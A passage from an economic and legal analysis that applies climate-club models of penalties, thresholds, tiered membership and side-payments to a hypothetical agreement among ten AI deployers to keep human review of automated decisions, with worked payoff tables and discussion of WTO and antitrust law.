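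In Bourany's model, the best carbon tax would be $130 a ton, with every country taking part, if free-riding were impossible. When countries can free-ride, the best agreement combines a $110 tax with a 50 percent tariff on outsiders. The lower tax brings in several developing countries in South Asia and Africa and some in the Middle East, which would refuse to join at a higher tax however high the tariff.

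They would refuse because a tariff can only take away what a country gains from trade. Once a country has stopped trading with the members, a higher tariff does it no further harm. In a later presentation of the work, Bourany calls this an impossibility result: no tariff, however high, can achieve both a high carbon tax and complete membership.

Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Nigeria stay out even at $110. They sell oil and gas, so a carbon tax hurts them badly, and they trade relatively little in other goods. The main version of the model puts no tariffs on fossil fuels. When Bourany lets members tax oil and gas from outsiders as well, these countries join too, and the club can reach the ideal tax. So a penalty hurts more when it affects something the outsider can't easily do without.

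The ceiling also depends partly on how important the founders are as customers. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour look for the highest carbon price at which every country would join, assuming that outsiders can retaliate and that a ton of carbon dioxide does $156 of damage.

| Founders | Highest carbon price with full membership | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
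| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |
| Ideal price, no free-riding | $156 | 41.0% |

The two models give different maximum carbon prices, partly because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour require full membership while Bourany accepts some outsiders. In both, free-riding keeps the price below the ideal, even when members choose their penalties well.

### The penalty that the ten deployers would need

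The penalty on a lone outsider must reach *c* − *d*, the $3 million a year it saves by staying out. Suppose each member can impose a cost of $500,000 a year on each outsider, for example by taking some of its business elsewhere. If nine deployers have joined, they impose $4.5 million on the tenth, which is enough because the tenth then gets $6 million by joining and only $4.5 million by staying out.

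The number of members matters as much as the size of each penalty. Five members would penalize each outsider only $2.5 million in total, so a sixth deployer would not join on its own, even though a group of ten would hold together once formed.

Now suppose the agreement covers more important decisions, so that review costs $8 million and brings $2 million to each deployer. Doubling both figures left the stable size unchanged when there were no penalties, but with a penalty of fixed size the agreement no longer holds. A deployer now saves $6 million by staying out, and nine members still impose a penalty of only $4.5 million. The agreement fails even though the gain from cooperation has doubled from $60 million to $120 million.

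The next table compares these cases with two that include business lost to rivals, which raised the advantage of staying out to $4.8 million.

| Case | Penalty needed on a lone outsider | Needed from each of nine members | Is $500,000 each enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $3 million | $333,000 | Yes |
| Cost and benefit both doubled | $6 million | $667,000 | No |
| Base case with business loss | $4.8 million | $533,000 | No |
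| Business loss and a private benefit of $2 million | $2.8 million | $311,000 | Yes |

If a penalty is slightly too small, the agreement can lose many members. In the doubled case, one of ten members would gain $1.5 million by leaving. Its departure would reduce the penalty on the next one to leave, and members would keep leaving until only five remained, the same number as without penalties.

The ten deployers could ask for less, as Bourany suggests. A $4.5 million penalty from nine members can sustain an agreement in which each deployer's review costs it up to $6 million and brings $1.5 million to every deployer. All ten would then review, gaining a total of $90 million a year. The stricter agreement would be worth $120 million if everyone joined, but only $60 million with five members, before counting the cost of any penalties.

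They might not agree on how much less to ask for. Nordhaus calculated which carbon price each region would prefer if a ton did $25 of damage and the tariff were 5 percent. South Africa's choice was $9, China's $14, the United States' $28 and the European Union's $38. Deployers with cheap reviewers and a reputation to protect would probably want a strict standard, while those making millions of small decisions would probably want a loose one.

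### If the saving from removing people keeps growing

New technology could eventually allow climate agreements to sustain deeper emissions cuts. *Climate Club Futures* (Nordhaus 2021) extends the analysis from one period to many and finds that neither trade penalties nor rapid progress in clean technology would produce deep cuts alone, because the cuts are too expensive without the technology and countries still free-ride without the penalties. Together, the two could achieve the goals of international climate policy, because technology would lower the cost of complying below the penalty.

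For an oversight agreement, better technology may have the opposite effect. Complying means keeping people in the process, and a more capable AI system increases what a deployer can save by removing them. It can handle more decisions, each of which would need a reviewer. It can also work faster, which makes the wait for a person longer relative to the rest of the job. If it makes fewer mistakes, the deployer gets less private benefit from having someone look for them.

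In the base case, suppose the cost of review rises by 10 percent a year while its benefits stay the same. After four years, review costs $5.9 million and staying out saves $4.9 million, which is more than the $4.5 million penalty that nine members can impose. The agreement would begin to lose members, although each review would still bring the ten deployers $10 million in total. An agreement that works when the parties sign it could therefore fail a few years later, even if the parties and the penalty stay the same.

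The cost of review could also fall if AI tools help reviewers by picking out the difficult cases or assembling the evidence, as clean technology helps countries cut emissions. If people can no longer improve an AI system's decisions, the agreement should stop requiring review. The agreement is in danger when review is still valuable to everyone but the saving from dropping it has grown larger than the penalty.

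Members could guard against this by tying the penalty to an estimate of what outsiders save and revising it every year or two. They could also share the cost of developing better tools for reviewers. But the most an outsider can lose by being cut off is what it earns from dealing with members. If a deployer earns $3 million a year from members but saves $4 million by dropping review, the threat of losing their business won't make it join.

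## Testing whether members would impose the penalty, and whether they may

Nine deployers could make the tenth join by each imposing penalties that cost it $500,000 a year, but only if the tenth believed they would. It might doubt this because penalties can hurt those who impose them, outsiders can retaliate, and the law may forbid the scheme.

### When a penalty pays the members that impose it

A threat is most convincing when the members would profit from carrying it out. A small tariff can be profitable for a large importing country. Suppose a country buys 100 units of a product a year, all from abroad, at $100 each. It imposes a tariff of $10 a unit, and sellers cut their price to $95 to keep its business. Buyers now pay $105 and buy 90 units. The government collects $900, while buyers pay $450 more and lose about $25 of benefit on the ten units they give up. The country gains $425 at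 the sellers' expense.

Hagen and Schneider (2017) explain in *Boon or Bane?* why the tariff has to be small. The gain from cheaper imports rises in proportion to the tariff, but the loss from trade that no longer happens rises with its square. Above a certain rate, which economists call the optimal tariff, the country's net gain shrinks. A tariff of any size makes the world as a whole worse off.

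Nordhaus relies on this effect. In C-DICE, an extra 1 percent US tariff on Chinese goods raises US national income by 0.1 percent and lowers China's by 0.018 percent. The US economy was larger than China's in 2011, so the United States would gain several times what China lost. Because a tariff makes the world poorer, either other countries would bear much of the cost or the estimate is too favorable to the country imposing the tariff.

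The 2025 US tariffs provide better evidence. They raised the average US rate from 2.6 to 13 percent over the year. Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?*, found that nearly 90 percent of the burden fell on American firms and consumers. But Freund, in *Tariff Incidence and Market Power*, found that foreign exporters absorbed 40 to 50 percent of the increase. Freund attributes the difference to how studies treat small suppliers. These are numerous and mostly passed the tariff on, while dominant exporters cut their prices. South Korean carmakers' prices, for example, fell by 12 percent when their tariff rose by 22 percentage points, according to WITA's column on these findings, *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock*.

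The next table shows what the invented country would gain or lose if sellers absorbed half of the tariff, as Freund's estimate suggests, or a tenth of it, as the estimate by Amiti and colleagues suggests.

| Tariff per unit | Sellers absorb half | Sellers absorb a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | +$97 | +$16 |
| $10 | +$425 | +$1 |
| $50 | +$625 | −$1,975 |

A 2 percent tariff, like those in Nordhaus's milder agreements, would in both cases benefit the members that impose it. A 50 percent tariff, the rate in Bourany's best agreement, would cost them a lot if sellers absorbed only a tenth of it. A judge should therefore find a threat of low tariffs easier to believe.

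A penalty can also be too profitable for the members. Each deployer gains $1 million a year when the tenth reviews. If each member earned more than that by penalizing the tenth, the members would prefer to keep it outside, so an agreement should give outsiders a right to join once they meet its terms.

### When the penalty hurts the members

Many penalties cost money for whoever imposes them. Nordhaus's example is European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which are likely to raise energy prices in Europe. Companies usually face this cost because they can't levy tariffs and can only stop buying or selling. A member that stops buying from a cheap outsider has to pay another supplier more.

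Suppose imposing the penalty costs each of the nine members $200,000 a year, and the tenth deployer stays out to see whether they will do it. As a group, they should, since the penalty would cost them $1.8 million a year and they would gain $9 million a year once the tenth joined. But seven members are enough to make staying out unprofitable, because together they cost the outsider $3.5 million and it saves only $3 million by not joining. Each of the nine would therefore like to be one of the two that keep buying from it. Punishing is a public good, so members are tempted to free-ride on it just as they are on review. The outsider also has a reason to wait, because the members might give up if they pay for a year or two and it still hasn't joined.

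Making the penalty harsher may not help, because punishments typically become less credible as they become more severe, as Barrett (2008) observes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. Penalties can also set members against each other. Under the Kyoto Protocol's rules, members could suspend a country's right to trade emission permits if it missed its target. Suspending a large seller would raise the price of permits and hurt members that buy them, while suspending a large buyer would lower the price and hurt sellers. Similarly, if deployers boycotted an outsider, members that compete with it would gain customers, while members that buy from it would pay more.

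Kyoto's main penalty had a more basic flaw. A country that emitted 100 tons too much had to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period. But the country had to consent to its limit for that period, so it could insist on a generous one. An oversight agreement would have the same flaw if it merely required a deployer that skipped reviews to do more of them later.

Members are more willing to impose a penalty that also protects them. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Barrett argues that countries believed members would enforce the ban because it would stop production from moving to outsiders. Similarly, a deployer losing customers to a rival without reviewers would want to shut that rival out. If a penalty wouldn't protect members, they could share its cost through a common fund and treat failure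 to impose it as a breach of the agreement.

### When outsiders hit back

Nordhaus's calculations leave out retaliation, but China has threatened a trade war over carbon taxes at the border, and in 2025 the United States threatened countries that supported a carbon price on shipping. Retaliation can turn a gain for the country imposing a penalty into a loss. Ignatenko, Lashkaripour and colleagues calculate in *Making America Great Again?* that a uniform tariff of 19 percent would be best for the United States if no other country responded. They also calculate that US welfare would fall by up to 3.38 percent if other countries responded to the 2025 tariffs in the way that suited them best.

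Hagen and Schneider (2021), in *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions*, examine what retaliation does to a climate club. They find that it makes membership less attractive in small coalitions and more attractive in large ones. The 2017 draft explains why with a model of *N* identical countries, *k* of which are members. Members put a tariff on every outsider, and outsiders put the same tariff on every member. A country gains β from each country that it taxes and loses ζ to each country that taxes it. Compared with having no tariffs at all, the incentive to be a member changes by

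(2*k* − *N* − 1)(ζ − β).

Because tariffs destroy some income, ζ is larger than β, so the change is positive only if *k* is greater than (*N* + 1)/2. Each country is in a tariff war with everyone on the other side, so it wants to be on the larger side. If six of ten countries form a group, each member is in a tariff war with four outsiders, but a member that left would face the five remaining members.

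Suppose that, among the ten deployers, each member's penalty costs each outsider $500,000 and brings the member nothing, and that outsiders can impose the same penalty on members. The table shows how much better or worse off a member is than it would be if it left.

| Members | If outsiders don't retaliate | If outsiders retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −$0.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| 7 | $0 | −$1.5 million |
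| 8 | +$0.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| 9 | +$1 million | +$0.5 million |
| 10 | +$1.5 million | +$1.5 million |

An agreement that all ten have joined is equally secure with or without retaliation, because there are no outsiders to retaliate. But retaliation does break up a group of eight that would otherwise have been stable.

Hagen and Schneider's draft also simulates the world economy, using the same 15 regions and range of climate damage and tariffs as Nordhaus's study. With retaliation, having no club is always stable, and tariffs strengthen a club only if its members produce well over half of the world's output. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage and the tariff is 2 percent, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year by starting a club alone, and China about $30 billion. In Nordhaus's model, which has no retaliation, the United States would gain $23 billion.

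In most of the draft's scenarios, adding tariffs would destroy an agreement that was already stable. Even a club that survives can leave the world slightly worse off because of lost trade, as the largest stable club does when a ton of emissions causes $50 of damage and the tariff is 2 percent, although it cuts emissions by 5.8 percent. The practical conclusion is the title of Hagen and Schneider (2022), *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*. In a summary of the published study, they add that trade sanctions can't work unless both Europe and the United States are members.

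In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, every country joins the club despite retaliation, partly because the founders are committed to it. Hagen and Schneider instead let any member leave. Anyone assessing an oversight agreement should therefore ask what would keep its founders in it during a trade dispute.

Members could also avoid retaliation by asking less of outsiders. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, proposes that members require outsiders to charge only a fraction of the members' own carbon price, low enough that outsiders would rather comply than start a trade war. Some outsiders may still be too powerful to penalize. Iverson cites an earlier study that concluded the United States might be "too big to punish" if the European Union and China tried to use tariffs to force it back into the Paris climate agreement.

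### Whether a treaty could forbid retaliation

Nordhaus proposes changing trade law through "climate amendments" that would allow members of a climate treaty to put a uniform tariff on outsiders and would prohibit outsiders from retaliating. The prohibition has to be part of trade law because a climate treaty binds only the countries that sign it, whereas most outsiders already belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

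But the WTO can't force countries to follow its rules either. If a country breaks them and refuses to stop, the WTO can only permit the injured country to raise its own tariffs. Barrett describes a case in which the threat of such tariffs worked. The United States put tariffs on steel in 2002, and WTO panels ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

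Under the climate amendments, members would therefore have to answer illegal retaliation with more tariffs. The rule might make their response look more legitimate, but they would need to trade enough with the retaliating country for the tariffs to harm it. The WTO's appeals body also stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments, so a country that loses a case can avoid a binding ruling by appealing.

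Amending WTO rules would be hard. Mavroidis and Tarr say in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* that the WTO's two earlier amendments took about twenty years to become law. In general, an amendment that changes countries' rights binds only those that accept it, and a country that expected to face the tariffs would have little reason to accept it.

### What trade law lets governments do

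The WTO's agreement on goods, the GATT, normally requires a country to charge all WTO members the same tariff. It also makes identical products hard to treat differently based on how they were made. Two steel bars may legally be the same product even if one came from a much dirtier furnace. Nordhaus accepts that a climate tariff would conflict with these rules, since its purpose is to penalize countries for how they produce. He would rather amend the rules than strain the existing exceptions, because doubts about legality would make the club less durable.

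The GATT's general exceptions include measures necessary to protect life or health and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources. A country that uses these exceptions must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably. Tarr (2024) argues in *A WTO compatible climate club that solves the free-rider problem* that earlier club proposals won little support from policymakers because they broke WTO rules.

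In April 2026, Mavroidis and Tarr proposed a club meant to fit the exceptions. Members would commit to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, with targets every five years. They would put high tariffs on carbon-intensive goods from outsiders and a surcharge of up to 10 percent on nearly everything else. Members that missed their targets would face rising tariffs too.

Mavroidis and Tarr base their legal argument on earlier rulings. In a dispute over palm oil, a WTO panel accepted that limiting greenhouse gases helps to conserve an exhaustible resource. Another ruling, on American rules to protect sea turtles from shrimp nets, required the United States to accept shrimp from countries that protected turtles by other methods. The proposed club therefore lets each country choose how to cut its emissions.

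The surcharge is probably the weakest part of the case. A tariff on shirts affects the climate only by pressuring the government of the country where they were made. Mavroidis and Tarr reply that discrimination is permissible if it is reasonably connected to the policy's goal. They acknowledge that the law is unsettled but expect a panel to agree with them. They also concede that the club may need the United States to join, or at least not to retaliate.

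Governments might instead invoke the GATT's security exception, which lets a country take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each country may judge for itself whether the exception applies, but in a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed. The exception is easier to invoke for controls on advanced chips, or for AI in weapons, than for a lender that doesn't review its loan refusals.

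### How an oversight rule would fare

Human review is part of how a deployer produces a decision, so an oversight rule faces the same objection as a climate tariff, that it dictates production methods in another country. But a government has a stronger argument when the decision affects its own residents. A rule requiring human review of every AI loan decision about them, whether the lender is domestic or foreign, protects local borrowers.

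Many AI decisions are services, which fall under a separate WTO agreement, the GATS. Under the GATS, countries owe foreign companies market access and equal treatment only for the services they have listed, so members may have more freedom in some industries than in others. The duty to treat all foreign countries alike is broader, and a penalty on outsiders would conflict with it.

The GATS also has general exceptions, but it lacks the one for exhaustible natural resources that Mavroidis and Tarr's argument depends on. Its exceptions cover human life and health, public morals, public order, and enforcing laws on matters such as fraud, privacy and safety. Human review of brain scans should fit the health exception fairly well. Human review of loan refusals would need a less certain argument based on public order or consumer protection.

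The penalty that is easiest to defend also puts the least pressure on outsiders. A ban on unreviewed decisions about members' residents relates directly to its purpose but doesn't affect what an outsider does at home. A surcharge on all of an outsider's exports would put more pressure on that country, but members would have to explain how a tariff on goods such as furniture relates to automated decisions such as loan refusals.

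The shrimp ruling creates another difficulty if the agreement's stated purpose is to reduce errors. An outsider could argue that a second AI system catches as many errors as a person does, so members must accept the outsider's services. The agreement should therefore state that its purpose is to keep people able to stop and overrule decisions. Members would still have to show that keeping this ability protects something the exceptions cover.

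### What antitrust law lets companies do

A group of companies would face different laws. After the AI company Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same, Felstead (2026) examined whether US law would allow developers to agree to a pause, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some types without considering the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is a classic example, and a joint pause looks much like one.

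The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. Companies have a better defense if each signs a contract with the same auditor, which tests their models and tells them when to pause, than if they promise one another to pause. Felstead points out that commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defectors make a pause more effective but also help prove that an agreement exists.

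Companies might reply that they were acting for safety. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risks are catastrophic and fall mainly on outsiders to the deal, but few companies would want to spend years in court to test that.

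The ten deployers' promise carries less legal risk than a pause, because they would keep making decisions and only add a check. A court would probably treat the promise as a quality standard and weigh its effects. Terms would be riskier if they capped the number of automated decisions, or if they raised every member's prices by fixing the time spent on each case.

A joint refusal to deal with outsiders would be legally riskier still. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress manufacturers that refused to sell to shops stocking copies of their designs. The court rejected the guild's defense that the boycott protected its members from piracy. In later cases, the court reserved automatic condemnation mainly for boycotts by groups that have market power or control something their rivals need. That limit wouldn't protect an oversight agreement, because its penalty works only if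 the members have such power.

Each deployer may generally decide for itself not to buy from outsiders. But if each decides alone, nothing commits it to refuse, and it can leave the punishing to others.

Felstead suggests two remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could issue guidance on when they would weigh a safety agreement's benefits instead of condemning it outright. Guidance would help, but state attorneys general could still sue, as could private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. A law requiring the restraint would be the cleaner remedy, because companies that obey a legal mandate aren't conspiring.

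Such a law could require deployers to use human review and have a public agency keep unreviewed services off the market. Members would no longer need to organize a boycott. But if the law applied to foreign deployers, it would have to comply with trade rules.

### Checks on a proposed penalty

- Calculate what each member would lose by penalizing the outsider it depends on most. Its purchasing records should show how much the next cheapest supplier charges.
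- Count how many members could fail to punish without changing the outsider's decision. If there are several, look for a fund that shares the cost and a rule that makes failing to punish a breach.
- Compare how much trade the members control with how much the likely outsiders control, and repeat the comparison without the member most likely to leave.
- Find the exception in trade law that the penalty relies on. Check that foreign and domestic deployers face the same rule and that the text accepts other ways of keeping people in control.
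- If companies are to impose the penalty together, find the statute that authorizes it. A favorable statement from a regulator is weaker protection.

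## Getting from a few founders to full membership

Nine members can impose a penalty large enough to keep the tenth deployer in the agreement, but five can't impose one large enough to bring in a sixth. An agreement that relies on penalties is therefore hard to start.

### Two stable sizes

The next table shows an outsider's choice when each member imposes a penalty of $500,000 a year on each outsider.

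| Deployers already in | Payoff to an outsider | If it joined |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.5 million | $2 million |
| 6 | $3 million | $3 million |
| 7 | $3.5 million | $4 million |
| 8 | $4 million | $5 million |
| 9 | $4.5 million | $6 million |

A sixth deployer would lose $500,000 by joining. Once six have joined, a seventh would break even, and if it joined, the other three would gain by following. Six members is therefore the tipping point, at which the agreement can grow without further help.

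A coalition of five is still stable, as it was without penalties, and a coalition of all ten is now stable too. All ten deployers would prefer full membership, which would give each $6 million, whereas the coalition of five gives each founder $1 million and each outsider $2.5 million.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett notes that sanctions make joining a treaty resemble a coordination game. Every party prefers to join if enough others do, even though supplying the public good is still a prisoner's dilemma. A deployer's decision then depends on how many others it expects to sign.

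Two outsiders could solve the problem by joining the club together, since each would then get $3 million instead of $2.5 million. Nordhaus's simulations allow such joint moves, so they provide little evidence about how a club gets past its tipping point when countries decide one at a time.

### Making the agreement wait for enough members

Barrett's 1997 paper on trade sanctions in environmental agreements proposes a minimum participation threshold. The treaty's duties and penalties start only when a stated number of parties have joined, so joining early doesn't put a party at a disadvantage.

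Suppose the ten deployers set the threshold at seven. Until seven have signed, nobody has to review and nobody pays a penalty.

| Other deployers that have signed | Payoff if it signs | Payoff if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | $0 | $0 |
| 6 | $3 million | $0 |
| 7 | $4 million | $3.5 million |
| 8 | $5 million | $4 million |
| 9 | $6 million | $4.5 million |

Signing leaves a deployer no worse off whatever the others do, and better off once six others have signed. A threshold of five would fail because the agreement would start with five members and never grow. A threshold of six would barely work because the seventh deployer would be no better or worse off by joining.

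With a threshold of ten, a single deployer can block the agreement. If all ten were alike, they would all sign, because every signature would be essential. But if review costs one of them $11 million a year, it would lose $1 million even with everyone in the agreement, so it would refuse and the other nine would get nothing. With a threshold of seven, those nine would go ahead and earn $5 million each.

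The other nine shouldn't want this deployer to review, since its review would cost $11 million and bring the whole group only $10 million. Barrett argues that sanctions are acceptable only against free-riders, not against parties that have no interest in what the treaty protects. An exemption would suit this deployer better than a penalty.

A high threshold also tempts deployers that would gain from the agreement to hold out for money. If all ten must sign, the last signature is worth $6 million to each of the other nine, or $54 million in total. If only seven must sign and nine already have, the last signature is worth $1 million to each of the nine, or $9 million in total, so the last deployer can demand much less.

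Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries that want to free-ride would bind themselves with a minimum participation clause. In their model, the countries negotiate the threshold and settle on one that sustains only a partial coalition. So deployers who choose their own threshold might not choose one that leads to full membership.

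The founders must also be willing to wait. Five signatories could earn $1 million each by starting at once, but under the threshold they earn nothing until two more sign. If they lose patience and waive the threshold, they are back in the small stable coalition. Waiting forgoes the total gain of $30 million a year that five reviewers would produce. A deadline for signatures would limit that cost, but outsiders would then know when the founders are likely to give in.

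A threshold protects early signatories, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to sign. The Kyoto Protocol's emission limits became binding only after enough countries ratified it, and Barrett judges that this condition did little to change countries' behavior. Conditional offers have worked no better. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy on condition that other industrialized countries adopt it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax.

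Real deployers also differ in how much they buy, so the number of signatories may not show how large a penalty they can impose. Seven small members might fall short of the $3 million needed to change an outsider's decision, even if four large ones would exceed it. The agreement could instead take effect when its signatories account for a stated share of the outsiders' sales.

### Starting with founders that outsiders depend on

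Large founders may not need a threshold. If two of the five founding deployers could each impose a penalty of $1 million, the five could together impose $3.5 million. A sixth deployer would gain by joining immediately, and the rest would follow.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour show how much the choice of founders matters for climate clubs. A club founded by the European Union alone achieves 33 percent of the emissions cut that an ideal worldwide carbon price would bring. The share rises to 45 percent if the United States is also a founder, and to 68 percent if China is as well. Carbon border taxes alone achieve 3.4 percent.

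These figures come from a model of world trade that uses 2014 data for 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. The founders commit themselves first. Members charge the agreed carbon price, trade freely with one another and impose the trade taxes on outsiders that benefit members most, while outsiders retaliate. The calculation then runs in rounds:

1. Find the countries that would gain by joining on their own, given the penalties that the founders impose.
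2. Add them to the club and recalculate the penalties, which are now larger.
3. Repeat until no other country wants to join.
4. Raise the carbon price and start again, until the club no longer reaches full membership.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also check that the founders end up better off than they are today. The shortcut avoids testing every possible club, which would take about 4.7 million calculations with a single founder.

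With the European Union and the United States as founders and a carbon price of $53 a ton, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join because they trade heavily with the founders. Russia joins in the second round and Africa in the third. China joins only in the fifth round, and India and Australia in the sixth, when almost all their trading partners are already members.

This sequence is a by-product of the calculation and not a forecast, since the model doesn't represent time. The method relies on membership becoming more attractive as the club grows. It usually does, because the penalties on outsiders grow too, but a larger club also burns less fuel, which makes fuel cheaper and a carbon tax harder to accept. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour therefore assume that leaving a large club damages a country's reputation. They also confirm that no country would want to leave the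 final club even without that assumption.

For an oversight agreement, the best founders are therefore the deployers or governments that outsiders most need as customers. Two large buyers might bring in their suppliers, and then the firms that sell to those suppliers. Five small deployers might never attract another member, even if they believe in human review. A judge can predict this in advance by listing each outsider's sales to the proposed founders and checking whether anyone would join in the first round.

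### Asking less of those that follow

Founders without that much power could ask less of outsiders, as in the tiered club that Iverson proposes. The founders form the first tier. Outsiders form the second and must charge a fraction of the founders' carbon price, called the match rate.

Matching gives the first tier a reason to do more, much as a donor's promise to match gifts encourages other people to give. Suppose that the first tier has a share *s* of the world's economy, emissions and climate damage, and that the match rate is *m*. In a simplified version of the model, the carbon price that suits the first tier best, as a fraction of the globally efficient price, is

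*s* + *m*(1 − *s*).

A first tier with a third of the world economy would choose 33 percent of the efficient price if nobody matched it, but 60 percent if the others matched at a rate of 40 percent. With a match rate of 100 percent, it would choose the efficient price whatever its size. A small group could hardly enforce such a rate, though.

Matching also saves money, because the first emissions cuts in any country are the cheapest. If a group with 22 percent of the world's emissions makes all the cuts itself, they cost 11.3 times as much as they would if all countries shared them efficiently. With a match rate of only 10 percent, they cost 2.5 times as much.

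Iverson's full model uses 2019 data. Its December 2024 version, which corrects an earlier calibration error, gives these results for a first tier made up of the European Union and the United States:

| Arrangement | Global abatement as a share of the efficient level |
|---|---|
| Every country acts alone | 7% |
| The two form an ordinary club that nobody else joins | 9% |
| Tiered club, with each founder setting its own carbon price | 16% |
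| Tiered club, with the founders setting a price jointly | About 33% |

In the last case the match rate is 42 percent and the founders charge 60 percent of the efficient price. This is less than Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's club achieves with the same two founders, but other countries don't have to accept the full carbon price. The match rate is the weak point of the calculation, because Iverson assumes it equals the founders' share of world output and calls that rule ad hoc and only roughly plausible.

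Every stable first tier pairs the European Union with the United States, Britain or Australia. Leading is worthwhile because of the second tier's matching, and a third founder would shrink that tier. If China joined the European Union and the United States, the match rate would rise to 59 percent, but the founders' carbon price would fall to 51 percent of the efficient level. China would go from gaining almost $70 billion a year to losing $10 billion.

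Suppose the five founding deployers let outsiders review only part of their own decisions, and that costs and benefits shrink in proportion. If outsiders had to do five sixths of the full review, refusing would save each of them $2.5 million, which equals the penalty that five members can impose. All five outsiders would therefore comply from the start, and each founder would get about $5.2 million instead of $1 million.

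But a founder could do slightly better by moving to the second tier. The remaining four could then enforce only two thirds of the full review, and the founder that moved would get about $5.3 million. The founders would need a contract or a law to keep them in the first tier.

The European Union belongs to every stable pair because it has a large market and low emissions relative to its output, so a high carbon price costs it relatively little. The equivalent deployer is a large buyer that can review its decisions cheaply, perhaps because it makes relatively few of them. Like China in Iverson's model, a company that makes millions of automated decisions may be more useful in the second tier, where even partial review would cover many cases.

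Other proposals adjust the terms to what each country can afford. In *Global climate cooperation after 2024*, Clausing, Aldy and colleagues (2025) suggest a coalition for heavy industry that would set carbon prices by a country's level of development and offer members market access, finance and technology. The Harvard-China Project's *Carbon-Pricing Clubs Could Cut Global Emissions* (2026) describes a study in which tailored terms more than halve China's loss of income from joining and turn India's loss into a gain. To join an agreement on human oversight of AI, a small lender or a public hospital might need similar concessions, such as more time to train reviewers.

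### Paying the first to join

Founders can also pay other deployers to join until membership passes the tipping point. With penalties in place, the sixth deployer needs only $500,000 a year, or $100,000 from each of the five founders, instead of the $3 million it would need without them. The seventh needs at most a token payment. Once all ten have joined, the payments can stop, because the penalties are then large enough to keep everyone in.

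The founders still have to commit to staying for a while, because with six members each founder gets $1.9 million after paying its share of the payment and could get $2.5 million by leaving. They should also promise the money only to the first two deployers that sign, since a standing offer would encourage everyone to wait for a better price.

*Side-payments* (Sælen, 2016) simulates clubs that grow through payments alone. The model has 141 parties, counting the European Union as one, and each member spends 1 percent of its national income on cutting emissions. A few enthusiasts start the club, then recruit one country at a time, beginning with the one whose cuts bring them the most benefit per dollar of compensation. Each recruit receives just enough to cover its net cost of joining. The enthusiasts leave if the club makes them worse off than they would be without it.

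The outcome depends on how much benefit a worldwide effort would bring for each dollar spent. The table shows the lowest benefit-cost ratio at which each club survives and the share of global emissions it then covers.

| Founders | Only founders pay | All members pay |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.8 (62%) | 2.4 (86%) |
| European Union | 2.9 (63%) | 2.4 (almost 100%) |
| United States and European Union | 2.1 (83%) | 1.9 (95%) |
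| Those two and China | 1.9 (84%) | 1.8 (95%) |

Clubs grow more when recruits help to pay for the next recruits, because each new member adds to the money available. *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2025) also finds that club size depends on who may pay: clubs have at most three members without payments and half of all countries when members pay outsiders. Full membership becomes possible if outsiders can contribute as well.

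Sælen's results rely heavily on differences between countries. If all 141 parties were alike, the benefit-cost ratio would have to reach 34 before any of these clubs survived. The enthusiasts are also unusually loyal, staying even when they could gain by leaving and letting the others carry on. The payments are politically difficult too, at $54 billion to $247 billion a year for the clubs in the table. At a ratio of 2, the club founded by the United States and the European Union would cover 95 percent of emissions, but it fails if poorer countries may not pay richer ones.

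An oversight agreement that relies on payments needs founders with money to spend and a large stake in public trust. They should approach the deployers whose review would do the most good per dollar, and pay into a fund before anyone else signs. The fund protects recruits, who need more protection than founders because a founder saves money if it stops paying, while a recruit that stops reviewing can lose its payments.

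## Comparing the theory with treaties and experiments

If the theory is right, agreements without penalties should stay small or require little of their members, and a believable trade penalty should make them larger. Real treaties provide only a rough test, because they differ in much more than their penalties. Laboratory experiments isolate the causes better, but the players are students with a few euros at stake.

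### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the most successful environmental treaty, has a trade penalty for outsiders. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members stopped importing the main chemicals from outsiders in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of outsiders' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

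Members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. They dropped the idea in 1993 because traces were expensive or impossible to detect. An oversight agreement would have the same difficulty, since a loan refusal that a person reviewed looks just like one that nobody reviewed.

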